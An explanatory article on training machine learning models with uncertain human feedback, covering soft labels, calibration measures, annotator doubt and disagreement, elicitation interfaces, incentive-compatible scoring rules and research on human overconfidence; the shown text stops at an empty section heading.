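# Training models on uncertain human feedback and recalibrating them around people's stated doubt

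## What uncertain human feedback is

Machine learning systems learn much of what they do from human feedback. For example, a person might mark an X-ray "pneumonia", pick the better of two chatbot replies, or correct a program that has misread a picture. People who supply this feedback in bulk are called annotators. Feedback is uncertain when the person giving it is unsure or has made a mistake, or when an equally competent colleague would have answered differently. Standard training methods ignore this uncertainty and treat each label, preference or correction as fact.

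*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Barker and colleagues, 2023) describes the strong form of the assumption, in which the person is an "oracle" who is always correct and confident and whose word should override the model's. Presumably nobody believes this of actual people, but the assumption persists because one firm answer per item is easy to collect and compute with.

### The doubt in an X-ray report

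Suppose a radiologist reads a chest X-ray and dictates "pneumonia cannot be excluded". Years later, a research team wants to train a disease detector. Paying specialists to relabel hundreds of thousands of images costs too much, so the team uses a program to convert each old report into a yes or no for every disease. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Expert Uncertainty Guided Generalized Label Smoothing for Medical Noisy Label Learning*, argue that this conversion creates systematic errors, concentrated where the specialists were unsure. Most methods for cleaning up medical labels assume that errors are random.

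Such hedges are common. In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) counted 2,066 tentative findings among the 14,049 structured findings in 1,473 chest X-ray reports, or about one in seven. "Likely" appeared 239 times, "may" 215 times and "cannot be excluded" 71 times. These phrases convey different degrees of certainty, which a yes-or-no label does not record. When six physicians compared 50 pairs of phrases, they agreed substantially on which phrase in each pair conveyed more certainty (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement).

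The detector receives the same label, "pneumonia: yes", for a patient with unmistakable pneumonia and for one whose radiologist recorded doubt and might have put the chance at 30%. After enough such examples, it reports high confidence on images that left a specialist in doubt, and the doctor who has to act doesn't see that doubt. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that a radiologist who sees 90% confidence on a malignant lesion may follow up less closely.

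Asking more experts does not help if a majority vote then decides the label. As Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, an image that six of ten experts call positive then gets the same label as one that all ten call positive. They scored image models on medical benchmarks against both the voted labels and the experts' average answers, and the ranking of the models often changed, sometimes including which model came first. On one task, spotting a collapsed lung, the two sets of scores had an R² of only 0.465, so one set accounted for less than half of the variation in the other. That figure is shaky because there were only four models per task, but rankings changed across datasets, so a hospital that compares models on voted labels may buy the wrong one. Lionetti and colleagues leave open whether patients fare worse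 as a result.

### How a model learns from labels

A classifier takes an input and returns a probability for each possible answer. Training compares those probabilities with a target, computes a penalty called the loss, and shifts the model's internal numbers slightly so as to lower it. This happens over and over, across many examples. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

L = −Σₖ tₖ log pₖ

Here tₖ is the target probability of answer k, and pₖ is the probability that the model gives it.

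A hard label puts all the target probability on one answer, say 1 for "pneumonia" and 0 for "no pneumonia". The loss is then −log p, where p is the model's probability for pneumonia, and it keeps falling until p reaches 1. A soft label spreads the target over several answers, say 0.6 and 0.4. The loss becomes −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.6. Using natural logarithms, a prediction of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 under the hard label and 1.85 under the soft one, while a prediction of 0.6 has losses of 0.51 and 0.67. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), which argues for soft labels, says that labels collapsed to a single answer produce false confidence on ambiguous examples.

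Hard labels can still preserve experts' uncertainty across many similar examples. If a hundred similar images are each labeled by one randomly chosen expert, and sixty of the labels are "yes", they pull the model toward a 0.6 probability of "yes". Majority voting loses this information because the majority on each image is likely to be "yes". A text-mining rule that always turns the same hedge into the same answer loses it too.

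A soft label of 0.6 can be the stated confidence of one radiologist who feels 60% sure. It can also be a share of the annotator distribution when six of ten radiologists say yes, which makes "yes" the voted label. Training uses the same arithmetic in both cases, although the numbers describe different situations.

### Calibration and its measure

Whether a probability deserves belief depends on how often things turn out as stated. Calibration is the match between stated probability and frequency: of the answers given at 80%, about 80% are right. In symbols,

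P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p.

The definition of calibration applies to people as well as models. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a radiologist who gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of pneumonia. The radiologist is calibrated if 30% of the group turn out to have it.

Take 100 answers, each given at 90% confidence, of which 75 are right. The gap is 15 percentage points, and since confidence exceeds accuracy, it is a case of overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this comparison to answers at mixed levels of confidence. It sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and averages the gaps, as the tutorial *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) sets out:

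ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, n is the total number of answers, accₘ is the share of right answers in the bin and confₘ is its average confidence. The 100 answers fill one bin, so the ECE is |0.75 − 0.90| = 0.15. If another 100 answers are given at 60% confidence and 60 of them are right, the ECE drops to 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075. The new bin's zero error lowers the average, but the answers given at 90% are as overconfident as before.

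Recalibration adjusts probabilities to match observed frequencies. In the small case, it would replace every 90% with 75%. Twenty-five answers would still be wrong, and nobody would know which, but people relying on the answers would have a better idea of how often to expect errors. A low ECE is therefore a modest achievement, and researchers usually report it alongside a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score when the reported probability equals the true belief.

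This assumes that someone knows which 75 answers were right. Suppose 70% of annotators would call an image A and 30% would call it B, and a model answers A with 100% confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated against the majority-vote label but overconfident by 30 points against a randomly drawn annotator, the reference that Tao and colleagues prefer for such cases. Anyone reporting calibration on contested items therefore has to state which reference they used.

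### Four sources of uncertainty that look alike

The ten radiologists from the earlier example could have split six to four for several reasons, each of which calls for a different response. All ten may have been unsure, each leaning slightly one way. Four may have overlooked something. The ten may belong to two schools that use different thresholds for diagnosing the disease, each confident in its own. Or the image may not contain enough information to settle the question.

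A person can be unsure of their answer even if nobody else sees the item, and the only way to find out is to ask them. Their doubt may have little to do with the item itself. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025), which proposes a way to record annotators' opinions together with their uncertainty, counts unclear guidelines among the causes and treats confidence as a sign of measurement noise. It makes sense to record the stated confidence, check it against outcomes, and pass it on as a soft label. Counting votes is a poor substitute, because people can disagree without any of them feeling doubt. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compared annotators' confidence, on a six-point scale, with their agreement about whether one statement follows from a text or an image. Confidence varied with agreement, but it stayed fairly high even on items that split the annotators.

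A mistake is an answer that the annotator would take back after a careful second look, so it should not be preserved as a valuable minority view. The annotator may have felt quite sure at the time, so asking how confident they are can fail to reveal it. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate momentary slips, caused by tiredness or distraction, from an annotator's stable tendencies, such as those caused by a lack of medical training. Slips tend to cancel out when the same person labels repeatedly or when many people label once. A stable tendency remains however many times the same person labels, so it calls for training, a different annotator or a statistical correction.

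Uncertainty in feedback also comes from disagreement between people. One annotator finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another does not, and both would answer the same way next month. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) calls this "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the two views cannot both hold. Neither label needs correcting, and a majority vote always discards the minority's labels. Keeping the distribution of annotators' labels, or modeling each annotator separately, preserves both views. Such disagreement is also common outside medicine. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of preferences between chatbot responses, in which over 30% of examples contained disagreement and fewer than a quarter of those cases were due purely to error. Major public preference datasets nevertheless keep a single label per comparison.

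Some items have no single right answer. In "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", the grammar does not determine whether the bird or the cage can talk, and using more annotators or more careful ones will not make them converge. The form of the question often hides this. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts forced choice, where a rater must pick one option, with a format in which the rater marks every reasonable option. If a hundred raters all think that both "yes" and "no" are defensible, they might split fifty-fifty under forced choice and appear to disagree, even though they would agree completely under the other format. The first step is therefore to change the question so that raters can give several answers or choose "maybe". Evaluators can then judge a model by whether its answer is among the acceptable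 ones.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) offers the best evidence of how well people can tell the four apart after the fact. In the study, four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label, then later judged all the explanations, including their own. An annotator who rejected their own earlier reasoning had made a mistake by their own standard.

In these data, Chew and colleagues found that annotators' odds of departing from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on other items, but their odds of withdrawing their own labels were about a third lower. This suggests that the departures were not simply errors, because annotators should then have withdrawn more labels on ambiguous items. The ninefold figure warrants some caution, because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the annotation patterns themselves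 and there were only four annotators. These limitations do less to explain the contrast between the two results.

Chew and colleagues also propose a test, based on measurement theory, for choosing how to treat the labels in a given dataset. If the labels vary mostly between items and annotators behave much alike, it is reasonable to assume a single shared truth and combine the labels. If they vary mostly between annotators, or between pairs of annotators who regularly accept or reject each other's reasoning, modeling each annotator separately or keeping the full distribution of labels fits better. They expect most real tasks to show a mixture.

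### The 2023 call, and what there is to recalibrate

The study by Collins and colleagues, researchers at Cambridge, the Alan Turing Institute, Princeton and Google DeepMind, tested, among other things, how models perform when an unsure person corrects them. It appeared at a conference on AI, ethics and society in Montréal in August 2023. In *How sure is sure?*, a University of Cambridge news article about the study, co-author Matthew Barker asked for "better tools to recalibrate these models", so that people working with the models can say when they are uncertain. Katherine Collins, the first author, said developers had worked a good deal on the model's uncertainty but much less on the person's.

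Collins and colleagues found wide differences between annotators, a few of whom were very poorly calibrated. This gives some support to the objection that people judge their own certainty badly, so their stated doubts would only add noise. Collins and colleagues reply that some people are well calibrated, and that forcing someone to sound certain about something they cannot see may be worse than accepting an imperfect number. That seems right, as long as a later step corrects the number, but "recalibrate" could refer to three different corrections.

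A tool can recalibrate a person's stated confidence. If the answers someone gives with 90% confidence are right 75% of the time, the tool treats their 90% as 75%. It can also correct words that express confidence. Wang and colleagues compared radiologists' X-ray reports with later CT scans, and for edema (fluid in the lungs), their method's recommended correction is to replace "likely" with "may".

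A tool can recalibrate the model's probabilities without recalibrating the person's. Temperature scaling, the standard method, divides the model's raw scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant above 1 makes the model less confident in all its predictions.

A tool can also change how much weight the model gives the person. In the systems Collins and colleagues studied, a user can make a concept intervention, which means correcting an intermediate, human-readable feature such as "lung lesion present". The user's value then replaces the model's, in effect giving the person a weight of 1 and the model a weight of 0.

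A simple weighted average shows how the corrections differ, though real systems may combine the two estimates in other ways. Suppose a radiologist estimates a 0.90 chance of a lesion and the model's estimate is 0.30. Replacing the model's estimate with the radiologist's gives 0.90. Recalibrating the radiologist's estimate lowers it to 0.75. With a weight of 0.6 on the radiologist, the average is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.57. If the model's 30% predictions come true 40% of the time, recalibrating the model as well raises the average to 0.61.

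Good calibration alone doesn't justify giving a person's feedback a large weight. A radiologist who knew only that a fifth of patients have lesions, and who said 20% for every patient, would be perfectly calibrated but would add no information about any particular patient. An overconfident colleague who reliably gives higher probabilities to patients with lesions than to those without them does add such information, and their feedback is useful once those probabilities are corrected.

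## Asking people how sure they are

Most labeling forms have no place for a radiologist to enter a confidence such as 0.90, so there is no number to correct or use. Researchers have tried several formats that collect one, mostly with paid online workers who label everyday pictures. All of these formats take annotators longer than giving a hard label. Researchers must then convert the answers into soft labels, using assumptions that the annotators never see.

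### Three words

The easiest way to add an annotator's doubt to a hard label is with a single word. The annotators of CUB, a widely used collection of bird photographs, described each bird on 28 features, such as wing color and beak shape, and marked their answers "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". They needed only one extra click and didn't have to think in percentages. Collins and colleagues, who used these marks in their 2023 study of unsure corrections, describe such scales as lightweight and popular in crowdsourcing.

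When an annotator marks an answer "probably", nobody knows what number they had in mind. One person's "probably" may be 60% and another's 90%. The mark also applies to a whole feature, such as beak shape, rather than to each option. Suppose an annotator calls a beak "dagger-shaped, probably", and the researcher reads "probably" as 70%. The other 30% could all belong to "pointed", if the annotator has ruled out every other shape, or it could be spread across all the remaining shapes. Collins and colleagues call the first case narrow uncertainty and the second broad. When they gave models different readings of the same marks, the accuracy of the models' species predictions changed, sometimes dramatically. Researchers can't tell from the data which reading is right, so a project that uses such a scale should define each word before anyone starts labeling and print the definition beside it. For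 example, "probably" could mean "right about three times in four".

### Two typed probabilities

Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, asked 248 online workers to label pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as frog, truck and airplane. For each picture, workers chose the most probable category and typed a probability between 0 and 100. They could add a second category with its own probability, and they ticked every category that the picture was definitely not. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10S, has 6,200 soft labels for 1,000 pictures.

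The limit of two was based on an earlier dataset, CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 hard labels per picture. For roughly 77% of the pictures, the labels covered only two categories, so two slots seemed enough for most cases, and the "definitely not" boxes could deal with the rest.

Typed probabilities capture doubt that counting votes can miss completely. If 51 annotators are each 51% sure that a blurry shape is a frog and 49% sure that it is a bird, their typed answers show a near tie, but all 51 hard labels are "frog" and the picture looks easy.

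They also leave some categories without a number. Suppose a worker types 70 for truck and 20 for automobile. Spreading the remaining 10 points evenly over the other eight categories gives each 1.25. If the worker has ticked all of those as impossible except ship and airplane, those two can get 5 points each instead. Sometimes the typed numbers already add up to 100 although a few categories remain unticked. Collins, Bhatt and Weller then moved a small share of the probability onto the unticked categories, reasoning that the worker must consider them possible. But the worker may have grown tired of ticking boxes, and with hundreds of categories, hardly anyone would tick every impossible one.

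The answers were fairly consistent. Each worker saw two pictures twice, and only about 7% changed their top category the second time. Those who kept it changed its probability by 6% on average. But repeating a picture within the same session is an easy test of consistency, and it can't show whether two people mean the same thing by "50%".

It is less clear whether the typed probabilities are worth collecting. Collins, Bhatt and Weller also built labels that ignored them and gave each worker's top two categories a probability of one half each. Models trained on these labels had a cross-entropy of 1.300 on held-out CIFAR-10H labels, against 1.281 for models trained on the full answers (lower is better). They conclude that the typed probabilities help, but the margins of error were about 0.06 on each figure. On held-out CIFAR-10S labels the gap was larger, though still within the margins. Much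 of the benefit may come from letting people name a second category.

### Draggable bars

For their later bird study, Collins and colleagues built UElic, an interface in which workers select the options that seem plausible and drag a bar for each one to show its probability. Skipping the implausible options saves effort when a feature has many possible values. Each of the 89 workers described the 28 features for two birds. Unlike the three-word scale, the bars show how a worker divides probability among the options. For example, a worker can put 70 on "dagger", 30 on "pointed" and nothing on "rounded".

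Answers clustered at 0, 50 and 100. Every bar started at 50, so a recorded 50 may be a considered judgment or a bar that nobody touched. Some workers also regularly gave totals above 100. This can make sense for colors, since 80 for brown and 80 for white may describe a two-colored bird that the worker sees quite clearly, but for other features it probably means overconfidence. Workers rarely selected the obscure color "buff", even where it was appropriate. An option that nobody selects gets a probability of zero, so the format records an oversight as certainty that the option doesn't apply.

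Collins and colleagues could not tell how much the interface contributed to poor answers. Measuring this requires an experiment in which participants already know what they should report. Crosetto and De Haan (2022) designed one in *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions* to compare their own click-and-drag interface with text boxes, sliders and a tool like the one on the forecasting site Metaculus. They gave participants the probabilities and measured how quickly and accurately they entered them. A similar experiment on UElic would show how many people leave a bar at 50 when the right answer is 80.

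### Yes, no or unsure

A more recent format avoids numerical ratings. For *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) showed 480 online workers pictures of handwritten digits, some real and some computer-generated to be ambiguous. For each picture, workers answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9.

Pavlovic and colleagues chose this format because earlier research had found problems with the alternatives. People estimate numerical probabilities poorly. When asked to tick everything that applies in a list, they tend to take the first plausible option and skim the rest, whereas a separate question for each option makes them consider it. Yes-or-no questions also produce better agreement between raters than Likert scales, which ask for a grade such as 1 to 5. The instructions contained no examples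 of a properly unsure answer, in case workers copied them.

To make a soft label, the researchers give each "yes" a weight of 1 and each "unsure" a weight of either 1 or 0.5, then divide each weight by the total. If a worker answers "yes" for class 7 and "unsure" for class 1, the label is split 50% to 50% when "unsure" has a weight of 1, and 67% to 33% when it has a weight of 0.5. Models trained on the two versions performed similarly.

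Dividing the weights by their total loses more information about a worker's doubt than the choice of weight does. Suppose a worker answers "unsure" to 7 and "no" to every other digit. The weight for 7 is 0.5 and the total is also 0.5, so 7 gets a probability of 100%, as if the worker had been certain. Answering "unsure" to both 1 and 7 also produces the same label as answering "yes" to both. Pavlovic and colleagues therefore also compute the share of the ten digits that each worker marked "unsure", which distinguishes these cases. Neither the label nor this score corrects for some people saying "unsure" more readily than others.

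None of these studies gave the same people the same pictures in every format, so we can't use them to rank the formats directly. For tasks with about ten categories, "yes/no/unsure" looks like a sensible default. Its worst losses happen when the researcher converts the answers, and a researcher who kept the raw answers can redo that step. When workers answer by setting bars instead, the researcher can't work out later whether someone meant to leave a bar at 50.

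### What the answers cost

CIFAR-10S annotators took a median of 32 seconds to answer all the questions about a picture, while CIFAR-10H workers took about 1.8 seconds to give a hard label. Six CIFAR-10S annotators therefore take 6 × 32 = 192 seconds per picture, and 51 CIFAR-10H workers take 51 × 1.8 ≈ 92 seconds. Models trained on the two sets of labels performed comparably, so asking the richer questions took far fewer people but about twice as much working time. The 1.8 seconds excludes the CIFAR-10H workers' training phase, but Collins, Bhatt and Weller still call the annotation time a significant limitation.

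Shorter versions of the questions would take less time to answer. Collins, Bhatt and Weller estimated the times below by assuming that each of the five inputs takes 6.4 seconds. This assumption is crude, since ticking seven boxes probably takes longer than typing a number.

| What each of six annotators provides | Estimated time per picture |
|---|---|
| Top category with its probability | 77 seconds |
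| Top category with its probability, and "definitely not" ticks | 115 seconds |
| Top two categories with their probabilities | 154 seconds |
| Top two categories with their probabilities, and "definitely not" ticks | 192 seconds |

The median "yes/no/unsure" worker spent 14.59 minutes on about 70 pictures, or roughly 12.5 seconds on each. Six of them would together spend 75 seconds per picture, less than the 51 fast annotators would. But a handwritten digit is easier to judge than a blurry photograph, so the format may not be as quick for other kinds of pictures.

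Fewer, slower annotators become the cheaper choice once each extra person brings a cost of their own. Say that every annotator needs c additional seconds per picture, for opening the file, studying the image and a share of the time spent on recruitment and training. The slow format then takes less time when

6 × (32 + c) < 51 × (1.8 + c),

which holds for any c above about 2.2 seconds. If a radiologist has to study a scan for a minute before answering anything, six slow answers take about 9 minutes in total, and 51 fast ones take about 53. This assumes that six radiologists would serve as well as 51, whereas Collins, Bhatt and Weller tested the idea only on everyday photographs. Often there is no choice anyway. A hospital may not have 51 radiologists, and a blind person who is teaching a phone to recognize their own belongings is the only possible annotator.

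When the doubt comes from disagreement between annotators, asking more people is better than asking each person longer questions. If 10% of the population holds a minority view, a random group of six will include nobody who holds it 53% of the time (0.9⁶). For a group of 51, the figure is under 1%. Longer questions don't fix this, because six people who are confident in the majority view will honestly say they are confident.

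A project can also ask the long questions only where they are needed, as Collins, Bhatt and Weller suggest. Suppose six people first give each picture a hard label, which takes 10.8 seconds per picture in total, and six people then answer the long questions for the 30% of pictures on which the first group split. The average is 10.8 + 0.3 × 192 ≈ 68 seconds per picture, compared with 192 seconds if six people answered the long questions for every picture. However, the first round would miss the frog that everyone is 51% sure about, because all six people would give it the same label.

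### Paying for honesty

Annotators usually earn a flat rate. The CIFAR-10S workers earned $8 an hour with a possible bonus of up to $1, and the UElic workers earned $9 with a $1 bonus that everyone received. Flat pay gives people no reason to misstate their confidence, but little reason to think hard about it.

A proper scoring rule ties payment to stated confidence in such a way that honesty pays best on average. The simplest one penalizes the squared error. Someone who reports a probability q pays a penalty of (1 − q)² if their answer turns out to be right and q² if it turns out to be wrong. If they really believe that they have a 70% chance of being right, the penalty they should expect is

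0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q².

If a person is 70% sure, reporting 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and reporting 100% gives 0.30. For any belief b and report q, the expected penalty equals b(1 − b) + (q − b)². The first term depends only on how unsure the person is. The second is the added penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals b.

A payment that looks fairer can reward people for overstating their confidence. Suppose someone who reports confidence q earns q dollars if their answer is right and 1 − q dollars if it is wrong. If they believe they have a 70% chance of being right, they expect to earn 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q dollars, which is highest at q = 1. Reporting 70% earns them 58 cents on average, while reporting 100% earns 70 cents. Anyone who understands this linear payment will claim to be certain of every answer they think is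 more likely right than wrong.

The squared penalty also has a weakness, because small lies barely increase it. Someone who believes 70% but reports 60% adds only 0.01 to their expected penalty. A person who dislikes risk may accept that in return for steadier earnings, and so move their report toward 50%. Economists therefore developed the binarized scoring rule, which rewards people with a chance of winning a fixed prize. If someone reports a probability q for an event, their chance of winning is 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. Anyone who wants the best chance of winning the prize should report honestly, whatever their attitude to risk.

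In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether people behave this way. Students at the University of Pittsburgh learned the chance, say 8 in 10, that a random draw had selected a red urn over a blue one. They then reported how likely red was, so the right answer was the number they had just read. Each group of about 60 students heard that accurate reporting gave them the best chance of winning $8, but the groups differed in how much else they learned about the payment.

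| Information about the payment | Reports that differed from the known chance |
|---|---|
| Chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% |
| The same chances, and a calculator to combine them | 32.5% |
| A verbal description of the rule | 24.5% |
| No details | 21.7% |

The students who saw the exact incentives were the least truthful, and the payoffs help to explain why. When the known chance of red is 80%, an honest report wins 96% of the time if the urn is red and 36% of the time if it is blue, or 84% overall. A report of 70% wins 91% of the time if the urn is red and 51% if it is blue, or 83% overall. The lower report reduces the overall chance of winning by one percentage point but raises it by 15 points if the urn is blue. Several students wrote afterwards that they had stayed at or near 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of winning whichever urn came up.

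Another group began without the numbers but saw their own chances of winning after each round. The share of their reports that were false rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two, which strengthens the case that the numbers caused the problem. The benefit of the calculator is less certain, because the overall drop could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Danz and colleagues also found the same pattern with the ordinary squared-error payment, where 39.2% of reports were false when students saw the numbers and 25.6% when they didn't.

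Repeating a number from a screen is very different from judging an X-ray, but the experiment also included a task closer to labeling, in which students saw balls drawn from the urn and had to revise their estimates. When the evidence pointed moderately toward one urn, students who saw the payoffs reported exactly 50% in 11.6% of their answers, compared with 2.9% for students who saw no details. In a labeling project, such answers would make the soft labels less certain than the annotators' real beliefs, and a researcher without access to those beliefs would have no way of noticing.

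*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa, 2025) confirmed the pull toward the center. It reanalyzed the original data, so it rules out calculation errors but doesn't show that the effect would recur with new people. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a review of many experiments, concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful answers.

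*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared simply asking people with two paid methods, the binarized scoring rule and a method in which the person's report decides whether they bet on the event or on a lottery with known odds. Both paid methods took more time and effort and made the answers less accurate, and the binarized rule reduced accuracy more. An earlier online comparison, *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021), found no difference in average accuracy when participants knew the right probabilities, though a flat fee was again the quickest. Some older experiments that Danz and colleagues cite found that paying for accuracy gave better results than not paying, so the question is still open.

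For most labeling projects, a fair flat fee and a plain request for honest answers seem the better starting point. A project that does use a scoring rule can truthfully tell annotators that honesty gives them the best chance, describe the rule in words and offer the payoff details on request. Of the 60 students who saw no details, only one asked for them. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about hiding the numbers from participants altogether, because that conflicts with the idea of using incentives, but the short verbal description worked almost as well as hiding them.

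### When nobody can check the answer

Using a scoring rule requires knowing which answers were right. A project can mix in some items with known answers and score only those, as long as annotators can't recognize them. This doesn't work for questions like whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, because they have no answer to look up.

One solution is to ask each annotator what other people would say. If an annotator forecasts that 30% of annotators will call the remark offensive, the researcher can check the forecast once the others have replied, so an ordinary proper scoring rule works. However, the rule rewards an honest estimate of how annotators will answer, which may be quite different from the annotator's own opinion.

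The Bayesian truth serum, which the behavioral economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards honesty about the opinion itself. Each person gives their own answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The score for the person's own answer k is

log(actual share of k / average predicted share of k),

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. The person earns a second score for the accuracy of their predictions.

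Suppose 40 out of 100 annotators call the remark offensive and predict that 35% of people will agree with them. The other 60 don't find it offensive and predict that only 20% of people will call it offensive. The geometric mean of the predictions for "offensive" is about 25%, so that answer scores log(0.40 / 0.25) ≈ 0.47. "Not offensive" has an actual share of 60% and a mean prediction of about 74%, so it scores about −0.20. The minority answer scores higher, which could not happen if annotators were paid for agreeing with the majority.

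This rule rewards honest answers because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a sample of what others think. Someone who finds the remark offensive expects that view to be more common than other people realize, and so expects their true answer to be the surprisingly common one. The proof assumes a large group who start from the same background beliefs, and it shows only that honesty is each person's best choice if everyone else is honest too. The formula is also harder to explain than the payments that confused the Pittsburgh students, so annotators would largely have to trust that it rewards honesty.

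Collins, Bhatt and Weller used the outward-looking question for CIFAR-10S, but without this formula. They asked annotators to consider how "100 crowdsourced workers" might respond, and cite evidence that this perspective makes answers more representative. For a blurry image of a frog, this does little harm, because a person's own doubt will usually be similar to the likely split among other people. On a contested remark, a person may be certain of their own view and still expect others to split evenly, so the researcher has to decide which of the two to measure.

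### Response time

Labeling software can record how long each answer takes, which gives a hint of doubt without asking another question. People usually take longer over close decisions. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick choices in psychology, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one answer or the other. If v is the strength of the evidence, a is the height of the threshold and the noise has a standard size of 1, then

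chance of the better-supported answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av)),

average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av).

With a threshold of 1 and strong evidence (v = 2), the person picks the better-supported answer 98% of the time and takes 0.48 seconds on average. With weak evidence (v = 0.2), they pick it only 60% of the time and take 0.99 seconds, so the slower answers are more doubtful.

A more careful person, with a threshold of 2, also needs about one second when given the strong evidence, but picks the better-supported answer more than 99.9% of the time. The first person's one-second answers are close to chance. Response times are therefore more useful for comparing one person's answers with each other than for comparing people.

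Even then, response time includes reading the question, moving the mouse and glancing at the phone. On tasks that take minutes, such as studying a scan, these can easily obscure the extra time that doubt adds. Very quick answers are ambiguous too, because a bored annotator clicks as fast as a confident one. Converting seconds directly into a soft label would be risky. It is safer to ask one of the longer questions about confidence when someone answers unusually slowly by their own standard.

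## Checking and correcting people's stated confidence

An annotator's "90%" is a subjective estimate, so a project that wants to use the number has to check how often such answers are right. Psychologists have checked stated confidence this way since the 1950s. They ask people questions with known answers and plot the share of right answers against stated confidence to get a calibration curve. A calibrated person's curve follows the diagonal, while an overconfident person's falls below it.

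### Overconfidence and difficulty

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed research on calibration for the US Department of Defense and found overconfidence on most tasks. In one experiment, 40 military personnel answered 50 two-option questions, such as whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They were substantially overconfident whether they gave their estimates as probabilities or as odds. British undergraduates and employees of an Oregon research institute had very similar calibration curves.

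The gap between confidence and accuracy depended on how hard the questions were. Across 16 of the reviewers' own experiments, counting parts of experiments separately, average accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People became less sure as the questions got harder, but not by enough, so they tended to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

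In a 1962 study, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp found both overconfidence and underconfidence in the same people. Undergraduates, trainees and experienced clinical psychologists read 200 personality-test profiles and judged whether each patient was in hospital for psychiatric or medical reasons. All three groups were overconfident overall. The undergraduates, for example, were right 70% of the time but 78% confident on average. On the easy profiles, however, the groups were right 87% of the time but only 83% confident.

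On some tasks, people's stated confidence is unrelated to their accuracy. When people guessed whether European or Asian children had drawn a set of sketches, or whether a stock would rise over the next three weeks, their accuracy was close to 50%, and their confident answers were no more accurate than their hesitant ones. The only correction that works in such cases is to change every stated confidence to 50%.

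Knowing a subject seems to improve people's calibration only by making them right more often. Psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge, and got 76% right on both. Their calibration was also the same on both, so their training had not made them better at judging the limits of their knowledge.

People who state the same confidence can differ greatly in how often they are right. In a college exam with four options per question, students put all their probability on one option in 77% of their answers, and 98.7% of those answers were right. In a study of stock market forecasts, participants did this in only 40 of 7,896 forecasts, and 12 of those 40 (30%) were right.

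People are also especially overconfident when asked to give a range for an unknown number, such as the length of the Nile. Moore and Healy report that ranges people are 90% sure about contain the right answer less than half the time. An annotator who estimates a tumor's size as a range therefore probably needs a larger correction than one who gives the chance that a tumor is present.

### How much the choice of questions explains

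When asked whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, many people will confidently and wrongly choose Ireland. If test writers favor such questions, people who would be well calibrated on a random sample of questions will look overconfident. Lichtenstein and colleagues call these questions "deceptive" and recommend making tests long as a safeguard, because a few bad questions can distort the results of a short one.

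Sorting questions by difficulty after the test creates a different illusion. Suppose a person has a 75% chance of getting each question right and says "75%" every time. If a researcher calls the questions this person got wrong "hard", the person will look badly overconfident on those and underconfident on the rest, purely through luck. Lichtenstein and colleagues checked for this by giving a hard test to 48 new people and an easy test to 45 others. The curves were essentially the same as before, so luck in the sorting could not explain them. The check does not rule out deceptive questions, because a question that misled the first group would mislead the second too.

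Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, ran three experiments designed to separate people's real biases from these statistical effects. They still found overconfidence overall, but little on two-choice questions and a lot when people gave ranges. It varied with the subject of the questions but not with their difficulty, which contradicts the older finding.

The dispute matters more for theories of how people judge their own knowledge than for a labeling project, which has to correct people's stated confidence whatever causes the error. But it implies that a correction estimated on one set of items can fail on another, so the test items should resemble the real work in subject, difficulty and format.

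### Differences between people

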